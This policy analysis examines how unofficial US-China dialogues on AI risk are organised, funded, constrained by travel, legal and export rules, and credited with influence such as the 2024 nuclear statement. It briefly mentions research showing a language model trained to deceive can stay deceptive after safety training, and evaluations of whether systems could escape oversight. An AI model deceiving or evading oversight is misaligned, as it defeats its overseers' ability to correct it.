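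The dilemma grew worse in later years, when some of the institutes that joined ASEAN-ISIS were government agencies and behaved like them. By 2005 the problem was familiar enough that Tan asked, in the subtitle of *Non-official diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, whether such diplomacy was "civil society" or "civil service".

Kraft compared these institutes with what he called Track 3, meetings of campaign groups and independent scholars who openly criticized governments. Track 3 participants could speak freely, but they lacked "an audience that is able and willing to do something" about what they said. Many also lacked expertise in security, which made officials even less likely to listen.

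Independence also did not make the groups' networks last. Kraft writes that the groups could not agree on priorities and that infighting "more often than not" made their networks short-lived. He gives no count of how many failed, so this is an expert's impression. Independence probably did not cause the quarrels, since campaigners for different causes would argue under any arrangement. But a ministry that pays for a dialogue can at least insist that the participants keep meeting.

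Government support has its own weakness, since it can end without a crisis if the supporter loses office. Job recalls that Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, promoted an unofficial security dialogue for the North Pacific in the early 1990s and that his successor abandoned it.

Levine and Doshi make a stronger case for closeness to the state, arguing that it can protect the people who travel. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations just before the September summit, they noted that two American academics whom the US government considers wrongfully detained had gone to China for academic purposes. If Xi publicly endorsed programmes such as Fulbright, they wrote, his support would give participants "implicit protection" from China's security services. They cite the International Research and Exchanges Board, which the United States established in 1968 and which sent generations of American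 specialists to the Soviet Union. A similar committee handled exchanges with China before Washington and Beijing had diplomatic relations.

An independent organiser, such as a foundation, can pay for a lawyer after an arrest, but it cannot tell the Chinese police to leave a visitor alone. Still, endorsement by the two countries' leaders protects people only while those leaders remain on good terms. An American student who arrived under a summit agreement would be at greater risk than a private visitor if China later wanted to send a message about that agreement.

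In a 2009 postscript, Kraft seemed resigned to the dilemma. CSCAP had accepted China's restrictions, and some of its study groups' reports had featured prominently in the official forum's meetings. But CSCAP's own leading figures admitted that it still had limited influence on policy. The network had given up independence for moderate influence, which may be the best most dialogues can expect.

His earlier suggestion, which was more hopeful, was that institutes with access to ministers should work with freer groups and carry their ideas into government. Something like this could work for AI. Scientists who sign public statements about red lines can say things that a quiet dialogue would avoid, and people who already brief officials could then raise those points with them.

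### Who is independent in each country

Neither American nor Chinese participants are fully free of government control, but they face different kinds of it. Most Chinese participants in AI dialogues work for state universities or for institutes tied to a ministry, the Party or the armed forces. They generally need their employer's approval to attend a meeting abroad, so an official can block a trip without giving a public reason.

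*Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate commentary on the 2024 Geneva talks, argues that the Chinese Communist Party considers international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts or company executives. According to the commentary, these people have had little power to shape the discussion since the government's campaign against the technology industry in 2021 and 2022, and few dare to contradict national policy. Chinese developers, academics and regulators constantly debate AI governance, but mostly in private. The commentary nevertheless concludes that unofficial channels can achieve much more than official ones, because they connect experts from across both societies and can at least help each side understand the other's institutions.

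American participants don't need the government's permission to speak, but they do need funding, and much of it comes with government conditions. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major source of research grants, moved from judging projects case by case to a full ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

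Since 2011 American law has barred scientists from using NASA's money for bilateral projects with China. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend this ban to all federal agencies and federally funded scientists, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Nearly half a million people and organisations commented on the proposal, and about 88% of the 50,000 comments the Post analysed were negative. The budget office intended the rule to take effect in December 2026.

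These rules concern research grants and would probably not forbid a privately funded dialogue. But a professor whose laboratory depends on federal money may hesitate to spend two days with staff of a Chinese military university, just as researchers under investigation withdrew from joint projects. Universities are cautious too. The University of North Carolina recently ended a study-abroad programme in China after new and unclear federal restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Younger Americans worry that time in China will disqualify them from a security clearance, and Chen cites a report that found this belief widespread.

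The main difference is that China can usually stop a participant in advance, while the United States mostly makes taking part harder. An American with a foundation grant and a tolerant employer can attend anyway and criticise the US government there. A researcher at a Chinese state university has no comparable way around a refusal. American participants are therefore generally more independent, but the gap is shrinking because almost every major American research university depends on federal money.

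### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese scholars who write about AI dialogue tend to ask for equal treatment from the United States rather than independence from their own government. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, according to aisafetychina. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as threats. This warning resembles the argument for scientific independence from the state, but it is mainly about American policy.

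In a podcast from the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, Xiao Qian and three guests from Tongji University, Fudan University and Alibaba's research institute discussed whether Track II is "merely talking". Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) lists shared terminology and industry's first-hand experience among the subjects they covered, and suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Including a guest from Alibaba, a private company, widens the range of employers a little, but the 2021 campaign gave Chinese technology companies good reason to stay close to official policy.

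Foreigners can find it hard to tell whether a Chinese scholar is speaking independently. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, called for the official US-China talks on AI to resume. The two governments did not announce new talks until May. aisafetychina stresses that the views it collects from such scholars are not official policy but do influence the debate within China. Zhao may have been giving his own opinion, or he may have known that officials would welcome the suggestion. An American at the meeting could have learned something useful in either case, since a scholar in Zhao's position would be unlikely to publicly propose something his government firmly opposed.

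Requiring Chinese participants to be fully independent of the state would be a mistake. It would exclude nearly everyone who understands how Beijing makes decisions, and officials there would be unlikely to listen to the few who qualified.

### Two channels and one decision

The value of independence is easier to see when one compares two channels together. Suppose an official dialogue is closed 30% of the time and an unofficial one is also closed 30% of the time. If their closures are unrelated, the chance that both are closed at once is

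0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

or 9%. If the same decision always closes both, they are closed together 30% of the time, and the second channel adds nothing as a backup.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Suppose that a government shuts down all contact 20% of the time, which closes both channels. During the other 80%, each channel has a separate 12.5% chance of being closed for its own reasons, such as a lost grant or a change of minister. Each is still closed 30% of the time in total, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Both are closed together for

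0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2125

or about 21% of the time.

| What closes the channels | Both closed | Days a year without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated causes | 9% | 33 |
| A shared decision 20% of the time, otherwise unrelated causes | 21% | 78 |
| Always the same decision | 30% | 110 |

An independent channel can therefore be a good backup even if it is unreliable. One that is closed 70% of the time for reasons unrelated to the official talks would leave the two countries without contact 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). The linked channel in the middle row would leave them without contact just as often, even though it is closed only 30% of the time. For a convener who wants a backup, how often a dialogue meets matters less than whether it would stop for the same reasons as the official talks.

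The two channels could also do better than 9% if closing one encouraged governments to keep the other open. The unofficial nuclear dialogue may be an example, since it grew in 2009 after China had suspended the official one.

Either government can end both official and unofficial US-China dialogues by refusing to let people travel. Conveners can't remove that risk, but they can avoid adding others. If the Treasury, which leads the official AI talks, also funded an unofficial dialogue, the Treasury secretary could end both with one decision. If a foundation funded the unofficial dialogue instead, that decision would end only the official talks.

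## What else does the durability of an unofficial dialogue depend on?

An unofficial dialogue also needs participants who can travel, laws that let them meet and talk, and enough money and committed people to continue. The evidence is strongest for travel and money, because problems with both helped end the US-China nuclear dialogue. It is much weaker for choices organisers can make freely, such as the timetable and the agenda.

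### Permission to travel

Officials often approve an unofficial dialogue tacitly, by not objecting to a trip they know about, but sometimes they make a specific request. In early November 2023, half a dozen senior retired American officers quietly met their Chinese counterparts in Beijing. Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side before President Biden's summit with Xi the following week, according to The Wire China (2024). After such a request, a participant can be fairly sure that the trip will not harm his reputation with that administration.

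Border officers may not know about this approval, or may ignore it. According to the Chinese government, US officers in Seattle refused entry in April 2026 to about 20 Chinese scholars who held valid visas and were travelling to an academic conference. Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026) reported this account, and the US border agency had not commented. President Trump was due in Beijing a month later, so the White House had little reason to want such an incident. Asia Society treats it as part of a wider shift, in which the United States scrutinises Chinese researchers more closely and China complains more publicly. The complaints may also deter some scholars from travelling.

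In November the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles issued a similar warning about Honolulu airport. It said officers had searched travellers' devices, revoked visas and held people in a federal detention centre until their deportation flights, according to Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks* (2026). Anyone reviving the nuclear dialogue's meetings in Hawaii would now have to ask Chinese guests to ignore the consulate's advice or take an awkward route.

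Americans worry about detention in China. On 3 June 2026, Chinese officers detained Min Zin, an American citizen who studies Myanmar, at the airport in Kunming, where he had arrived for a three-day workshop on economic cooperation. China says it suspects him of espionage, which the US government denies. He had not been charged by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *A U.S. scholar was invited to China. Then he vanished*. The think tank he founded had regular exchanges with Chinese think tanks, according to Associated Press' *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (2026).

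The case is alarming for organisers because Min Zin had taken the usual precautions. A Chinese professor had invited him, and he had attended a conference with Chinese government support eight months earlier without trouble. But he was an unusual visitor, having taken part in Myanmar's 1988 uprising as a student and studied ethnic conflict in a country on China's border. American officials suspect that his activism and the US government funding behind some of his research drew the attention of Chinese security services. Few AI researchers have a similar political past, but many American ones have had government grants.

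The risk to any one visitor is probably small. *China says US national arrested on suspected espionage* (ul Khaliq, 2026) cites New York Times figures showing that about 200 Americans in China are in detention or under exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. They include people in prison for drug offences and others caught up in business disputes. However, a participant has no good way to estimate his own risk. *US warns Americans about exit bans and 'unjust' detention in popular destination* (McGreal, 2026) reports that in September US officials told Americans in China to "keep a low profile". Nobody has counted how many people have turned down invitations because of this risk.

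Some experts were still travelling in the spring. About two weeks after the Seattle warning, three American researchers went to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). They went before Min Zin's detention, so their trip is not evidence of how that case affected later visits.

Meeting in a third country means neither side has to deal with the other's police and border officers. Participants must still get any permission they need to leave home, and they may need another visa. Guest and colleagues note that visa problems sometimes kept people away from the Pugwash conferences. They suggest two countries as venues, Singapore and Switzerland. Singapore admits both Americans and Chinese for short visits without a visa, but Chinese citizens generally need one for Switzerland.

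Meeting by video removes the need to travel. American and Chinese scholars met online in October 2025, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea (Georgetown University, 2025). But video calls leave out the informal conversations that organisers value most, and people may be more guarded when they cannot tell who else is listening.

### The Chinese law on foreign organisations

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, limits who can hold a meeting in mainland China. A foreign think tank or charity may register an office if it has an approved Chinese sponsor and accepts police supervision. For an occasional event, it needs only a Chinese partner, which must report the event to the police at least 15 days beforehand. Police can shut down an unreported event and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. Separate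 rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes, but a policy think tank cannot count on being covered by them.

The law makes an American convener depend heavily on its Chinese partner. If the partner loses interest, the convener has to find another institution willing to vouch for the event to the police before it can bring the same people together in Beijing again.

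The law has not stopped well-connected conveners. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in Beijing more than two years after the law took effect. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held separate dialogues in Guizhou and Beijing, each with a Chinese partner. There is no public record of a US-China AI dialogue ending because of the law. It probably does more to prevent new dialogues, because a small American group without Chinese contacts would struggle to find a partner.

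### What technical experts may say

American export rules apply to knowledge as well as goods. If an American engineer explains an unpublished technique to a Chinese colleague over dinner in Dubai, that can count as an export. Published information is exempt, and so is most basic research that its authors intend to publish. For anything else, whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the recipient.

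Whether an American may share technical information can depend more on who receives it than on the technology. The Chinese leader of the Brookings-Tsinghua project works at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on a US trade blacklist called the Entity List since 2015. An American may meet the university's staff, but would generally need a licence to give them technical information that is not public, even if it is fairly ordinary. Separate sanctions lists forbid most dealings with the people and companies on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that national guidelines commonly tell academics to check foreign partners against these lists. The NeurIPS organisers applied the wrong list even though they had consulted lawyers.

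Chinese participants have to be careful too. In 2023, China extended its counter-espionage law beyond state secrets to documents and data related to national security, without defining which ones qualify.

Participants can freely discuss what published research implies about loss of control. For example, researchers have shown that a language model trained to deceive can remain deceptive after standard safety training. Scientists from both countries can debate how developers should respond without revealing anything new. By contrast, an American should get legal advice before explaining how a company tests an unreleased model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. Such tests may include hazardous details, and describing them could reveal how the model was built. The Thailand group planned in 2024 to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons, so its members may well have faced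 this problem.

The best-known guidance on choosing topics is *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), from IAPS, the think tank that also published the 2023 advice by Guest and colleagues. It covers the danger that participants will spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and the danger that they will reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. Even a careful speaker can reveal this without giving away technical detail. If an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its newest model poses that danger.

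Even pure safety research can spread useful knowledge. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave as intended, which makes the models safer but also more useful to customers and armies. Guest and Williams therefore recommend research that does little to improve a system's abilities. One example is multi-agent safety, which aims to prevent accidents when several AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs damaged financial markets. The subject also suits a US-China dialogue because neither country can control how the other's systems behave when they interact with its own.

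Later work has been more cautious about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The 2024 brief listed some technical details of evaluations among its lower-risk topics, particularly tests of whether a system could escape human oversight. A year later Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 that included an IAPS researcher, compared four possible areas of cooperation. They judged evaluations and shared computing infrastructure to be harder than agreeing on safety procedures or developing ways to verify claims about AI systems. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the official talks would fall into one of the harder areas, though the group did not advise against cooperating on those.

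Another way to choose a topic is to look for what both countries already say they care about. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how a system works and to make systems reliable. However, the analysis ended in mid-2024, before Trump revoked the presidential order that supplied much of the American material. Agreement on paper may also be a poor guide to what people can achieve in a meeting, since the experienced officials in Kimmel's poll doubted that most topics were feasible.

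### Donors

A dialogue with one donor depends on that donor's patience and reputation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran an exchange for American and Chinese scholars, with conferences in both capitals in 2023. *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* lists travel limits and research funding among the topics on the agenda. In the final report's acknowledgements, CSIS (2024) wrote that the project "would not have been possible" without the Henry Luce Foundation, thanked the foundation's staff for their guidance, and referred to the initiative's "conclusion". Projects like this have an end date, so they stop unless someone pays to continue them.

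A dialogue is more likely to last if it has several donors. If each donor has a 20% chance of withdrawing in any year, a single donor has a 33% chance of staying for five years. With three donors, any of which could support at least a smaller programme, the chance that at least one stays is about 70%. The advantage is smaller if donors tend to leave together, for example because Congress has begun to investigate foundations that fund contacts with China.

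A donor can also damage a dialogue. Much of the early money for Pugwash came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues report that his funding seems to have reduced the conferences' credibility in the United States. A modern organiser could face similar suspicion for taking money from the China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong, which CSIS also thanked. Pugwash continued despite its reputation, so a controversial donor may do more harm to a dialogue's influence than to its ability to keep meeting.

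### Founders and successors

Well-known founders can attract participants and gain access to government officials, but that access is hard to pass on to successors. Henry Kissinger and Tang Jiaxuan, a former Chinese state councillor, chaired the meeting that launched a long series of Track II talks, according to Beijing Review (2023). Kissinger was still discussing AI risks with Xi in 2023, the year he died, and few other private Americans could expect the same access in Beijing.

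An institution can replace a founder if it wants the dialogue to continue. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue slowed around when John Allen left but recovered under new American leaders. A dialogue that one professor ran from his own office might not have recovered.

Organisers also have to decide how many people to replace at each round. Guest and colleagues point out that returning participants trust each other more and know the rules, while newcomers widen the network. Newcomers may also bring expertise the first group lacked. For instance, a group that began by discussing autonomous weapons in 2019 may have had nobody who understood large language models. Keeping a small core and changing the specialists would be a reasonable compromise, but conveners publish too little about attendance to show how well that works.

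Younger participants are harder to find than they used to be. *Working Group*, the U.S.-China Education Trust's account of meetings in China, reports concern that fewer Americans are pursuing graduate study and long-term research there. It also notes that universities face more scrutiny and need clearer compliance guidance. One remedy is to bring people together early in their careers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs an annual forum for leaders under forty alongside its Track II dialogues. Conveners of AI dialogues could reserve a few seats for people of that age, who are often closer to the technical work than senior figures are.

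### Timetable, agenda and discretion

A regular date helps because participants keep it free and somebody has to decide to cancel it. On 20–22 October 2025, American and Chinese experts met in Guizhou for the 15th annual round of an off-the-record security dialogue, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. They met in the middle of the dispute over rare earths and tariffs. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has also lasted, though it meets irregularly. A regular timetable is therefore useful but not essential, and it may partly reflect the commitment that keeps a dialogue going.

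The case for a narrow agenda is even less clear. The Track II dialogue on the digital economy has reached its eighth round with a very broad agenda. The joint text from that round, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), covers matters as contentious as Washington's part-ownership of the chipmaker Intel and its levy on Nvidia's chip sales to China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published advice that the official AI talks should start with one or two of the most tractable subjects, which is sensible for negotiators who need results. But narrow topics may help people make progress without making their dialogue last longer.

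Military AI was the main subject of two of the longest-running US-China dialogues on AI, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the Thailand group. Yet in the IAPS advice, Guest and colleagues suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, because participants tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. That advice was for meetings of computer scientists about loss of control, and aimed to make those meetings useful. A military subject can make a discussion more adversarial and still give both governments a reason to let it continue.

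Guest and colleagues also favour inviting people from other countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers, but they admit that this can backfire. Of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. A meeting with many foreign experts could therefore look to Beijing like a meeting of China's critics.

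Discretion protects participants from attack at home. US President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges, according to a history that Guest and colleagues cite. Openness has also worked. When biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, the main organiser, Paul Berg, invited journalists. He thought their presence kept the public from seeing the event as a secretive meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. An AI dialogue can combine the two approaches, as Guest and colleagues suggest, by keeping individual remarks private while publishing a summary and some participants' names.

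### Papers, interpreters and definitions

Prepared papers give cautious participants something safe to say. A Chinese researcher can have her employer clear a text before she travels, and an American company can have its lawyers check one. But participants may simply read their papers aloud. Organisers can avoid this by circulating the papers in advance and using the meeting for questions.

Made-up scenarios help people discuss events without seeming to accuse each other. The Thailand group called the countries in its exercise Green-Land and Blue-Land. One American participant told DefenseScoop that such exercises had led the Chinese side to go beyond general principles and discuss practical details. That is one side's account, but it would help explain how the group got as far as drafting test standards.

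Interpreters need to understand machine learning as well as both languages. Guest and colleagues warn that translation slows conversation, while choosing only fluent English speakers would exclude some valuable experts. They also recommend glossaries, partly because an earlier one seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security. CISS reported that the Brookings-Tsinghua teams were still doing this kind of terminology work in late 2025. A group with many terms left to define has a reason to meet again even when relations are too poor for anything more ambitious.

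### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks these conditions by how strongly the record of real dialogues links them to continuity. A condition near the bottom may still matter a great deal for the quality of the discussion.

| Rank | Condition | Who controls it | Evidence that it affects continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to meet and travel | Governments | Strong: the nuclear dialogue missed two rounds when its Chinese hosts offered no date, after visa and airport trouble |
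| 2 | Reliable money | Organisers and donors | Strong, but mainly from one case: the Pentagon closed the nuclear dialogue |
| 3 | Freedom from fear of detention | Governments | Moderate: well-documented incidents, but no count of people who stayed away |
| 4 | Replacing founders and participants | Mostly organisers | Moderate: Brookings survived a change of leader, though its dialogue slowed |
| 5 | Regular dates | Organisers | Weak: one annual dialogue has reached its 15th round, but an irregular one has also lasted |
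| 6 | Discretion, papers, interpreters and definitions | Organisers | Weak: lasting dialogues use them, but failed ones may have done so too |
| 7 | Workable rules on NGOs and exports | Governments | Weak: the rules are strict, but no AI dialogue is publicly known to have ended because of them |
| 8 | A narrow agenda | Organisers | Mixed: broad dialogues have also lasted |

Organisers can do little about the first and third conditions beyond choosing a safer venue. They have more control over funding, so finding a second donor is a better use of their time than perfecting the agenda.

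The design choices rank low partly because they have been tested so little. Guest and colleagues based their advice on three earlier series of events, handbooks for Track II organisers and their own experience, which they say included little direct work on safety dialogues. Conveners could gather better evidence with little effort by recording each time they postpone a meeting or lose a participant, and why.

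## Can unofficial dialogue do the work of official talks?

Unofficial dialogue can do much of the preparation for official talks, but it cannot replace them, because scholars and retired officials cannot commit a government, order a company to hand over its records or decide how to answer an attack. They can compare definitions, draft procedures and find out what the other side fears. This preparation has to reach the people who make decisions, and it is hard to prove that it did even in the best-documented cases.

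### How ideas reach governments

The most direct route is for participants to brief officials on what they heard. Some organisers plan for this from the start. NTI (2026) described a possible project on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts would agree on recommendations at the Track II level, then give them to decision-makers in each country who were considering or carrying out such a review. The recommendations might include ways to give leaders more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

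People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Colin Kahl brought recent knowledge of the Pentagon to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. A participant who moves into industry may have more immediate influence on safety than one who joins a ministry, because companies build and test the most advanced systems.

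A third route is shared vocabulary that negotiators can borrow, and here officials have also influenced scholars. In 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the glossary had taken ten years of difficult discussions and encouraged the Brookings-Tsinghua teams to attempt their own, according to the transcript of Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Her colleague Dong Ting said the work on terms gave the teams something to discuss when more substantive dialogue had become difficult. The teams tried to find out why each side understood phrases such as "meaningful human control" differently.

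Finally, experts can write drafts for officials to adopt. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson and other members of both Brookings-Tsinghua delegations published proposals on military AI. Officials can copy from such texts without crediting anyone, which suits them but makes the copying hard to trace. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which a network of research institutes had recommended, is a rare case that can be traced.

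### The strongest historical case

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews with people on both sides to study how scientists, physicians and peace campaigners influenced Soviet arms policy from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. Two of the movements he covered, Pugwash and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Nuclear testing is a good example of how such influence could work. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' test sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged the Soviet side of the project. By July, American scientists were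 recording ground movements near the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring on their territory for decades, so this was a remarkable result for a private group. The centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways in, but it helped here because a scientist who persuaded the leader could change policy quickly. The same scientists had much less effect in Washington. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

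Reviewers of Evangelista's work agreed that activists mattered as well as governments, but differed on how much. Andrew Bennett, writing in *Slavic Review*, thought Evangelista had shown that activist groups can affect security policy, contrary to standard models. Valerie Sperling, in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, drew the more cautious lesson that citizens could bring "some amount of pressure" to bear on the Soviet regime.

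Many observers, however, consider the activists' influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War, according to the publisher's summary of Evangelista. Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*, a review for *Physics Today*, dismissed the belief that Reagan's hard line was vital as "conservative mythology". But Abrams had helped to found the physicians' movement, so he was hardly neutral.

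To prove that unofficial contacts changed a decision, a historian has to show that the idea came from outside government, that it reached the leader, and that the leader would otherwise have decided differently. Archives and interviews can often establish the first two, but the third is much harder to show. Gorbachev already wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, and he may have listened to Velikhov because their views agreed. The scientists' influence is easier to see in the method than in the aim, since economic pressure might explain why Gorbachev wanted a test ban but not why he allowed American seismometers in Kazakhstan.

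### Who produced the nuclear statement?

The same problem arises with the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had already agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and some participants believe their work contributed to the statement.

Their claims vary in strength. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl said that Track II discussions had revealed this area of agreement and that the presidents had then "endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, appeared to credit the publication of a common glossary. That is unlikely, because the two sides published separate glossaries and the American one came out only eleven weeks before the summit. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the broadest claim, that five years of the dialogue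 laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

The official account describes a long government effort. On 2 June 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out plans for arms control in a speech covered by Truthout's *Biden Administration Signals Openness to Nuclear Talks With Russia and China* and Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The plans included a global accord that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to the Deccan Herald article. Hopes rose before Biden and Xi met that November, when the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* noted that no joint announcement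 followed. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat.

In Lima a year later, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar commitment in Seoul and asked what had changed. "I can't speak to their decision-making," Sullivan replied (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not mention unofficial dialogue in his answers about the statement. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would separate itself from Moscow by agreeing to it. He called Track II discussions valuable, but he did not credit them with this result and insisted that they were no substitute for government talks.

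Those negotiations alone may explain the statement. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* took it as a sign that the two governments had held much deeper talks than outsiders had guessed. Kimmel also mentions that they launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

Another possibility is that there was little to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favoured human control for its own reasons, so officials had only to settle when and how to announce it. The timing suited Biden. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was his last meeting with Xi as president and that he wanted to cement what progress he had made. China's official summary repeated the point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'*, so Beijing was willing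 to be publicly associated with it.

But China declined to endorse the principle in 2023, which is odd if it had favoured it all along. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests "reactive devaluation" as an explanation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. The United States had also already made the same promise on its own, so China would have gained nothing new by agreeing.

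Unofficial dialogue could plausibly have helped with this difficulty. A principle looks less like an American demand once Chinese scholars, one of them from a military university, have accepted it after years of discussion. The scholars may also have reassured officials in Beijing that agreeing had no hidden drawbacks. But other groups might deserve part of the credit. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Liu, 2024) describes a separate Track II dialogue on arms control and strategy that goes back 20 years. Evidence from the Chinese side is missing, since no official there has publicly said that a report from any of these meetings changed his mind.

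A useful unofficial dialogue may still not deserve credit for the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that official negotiations alone had a 50% chance of producing the statement by November 2024, and unofficial work raised the chance to 60%. In 100 such cases, the statement would appear 60 times, but it would have appeared 50 times anyway. The unofficial work would have made the difference in only 10 of the 60 successes, or about 17%. A ten-point increase in the chance of an agreement on nuclear weapons would still be well worth the small cost of the meetings.

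### Two groups of experts, twelve topics

Opinions also differ on what official talks could do with the preparation. For his 2026 poll, published in ChinaTalk, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for a US-China government dialogue on AI safety. The former officials had all taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Respondents gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on it, and one for value, meaning the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

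Both groups thought cooperation on these topics was valuable, though the Track II group considered them more urgent. They disagreed much more about feasibility, where the former officials rated only two topics above 50% and the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics did best:

- preventing AI models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
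- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

With groups this small, one person can noticeably change a result. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 2 to 4, the average would rise by 0.29 points, or about 7% of the range of possible scores. Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals. The former officials were all American, so the poll does not show what Chinese negotiators would consider feasible.

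The gap may exist because former officials know how agreements fail. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's state visit in 2015, when the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on a government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. It was unenforceable and did not last long. Scholars could draft a similar promise about AI without ever having to find out whether it works.

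Alternatively, the officials may be too pessimistic. They may be judging AI by earlier disputes over hacking and trade, in which one country's gain was often the other's loss. But neither government benefits if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen. Track II participants have also spent more time discussing these risks with Chinese experts.

However, people who think progress is impossible tend not to keep attending Track II meetings, so that group probably leans optimistic. The feasibility question was also about what governments can achieve, and former officials have more direct experience of that. Their estimates of feasibility therefore deserve more weight, while Track II participants' views may be a better guide to which technical questions are ready for discussion. Returning to the same twelve topics after several rounds of the SI Dialogue would be a useful check.

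### Objections to unofficial talks

Critics' common complaint that dialogue produces no results applies to official talks too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the Geneva meeting failed to make meaningful progress. An unofficial meeting can be useful even without an agreement. In the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole thinks these were among the most useful things the teams did, because they weakened the dangerous argument that the other side does not understand the risks and will rush ahead, so one's own side must cut corners too. The memos could have this effect more widely only if they reached people in government who believed the argument.

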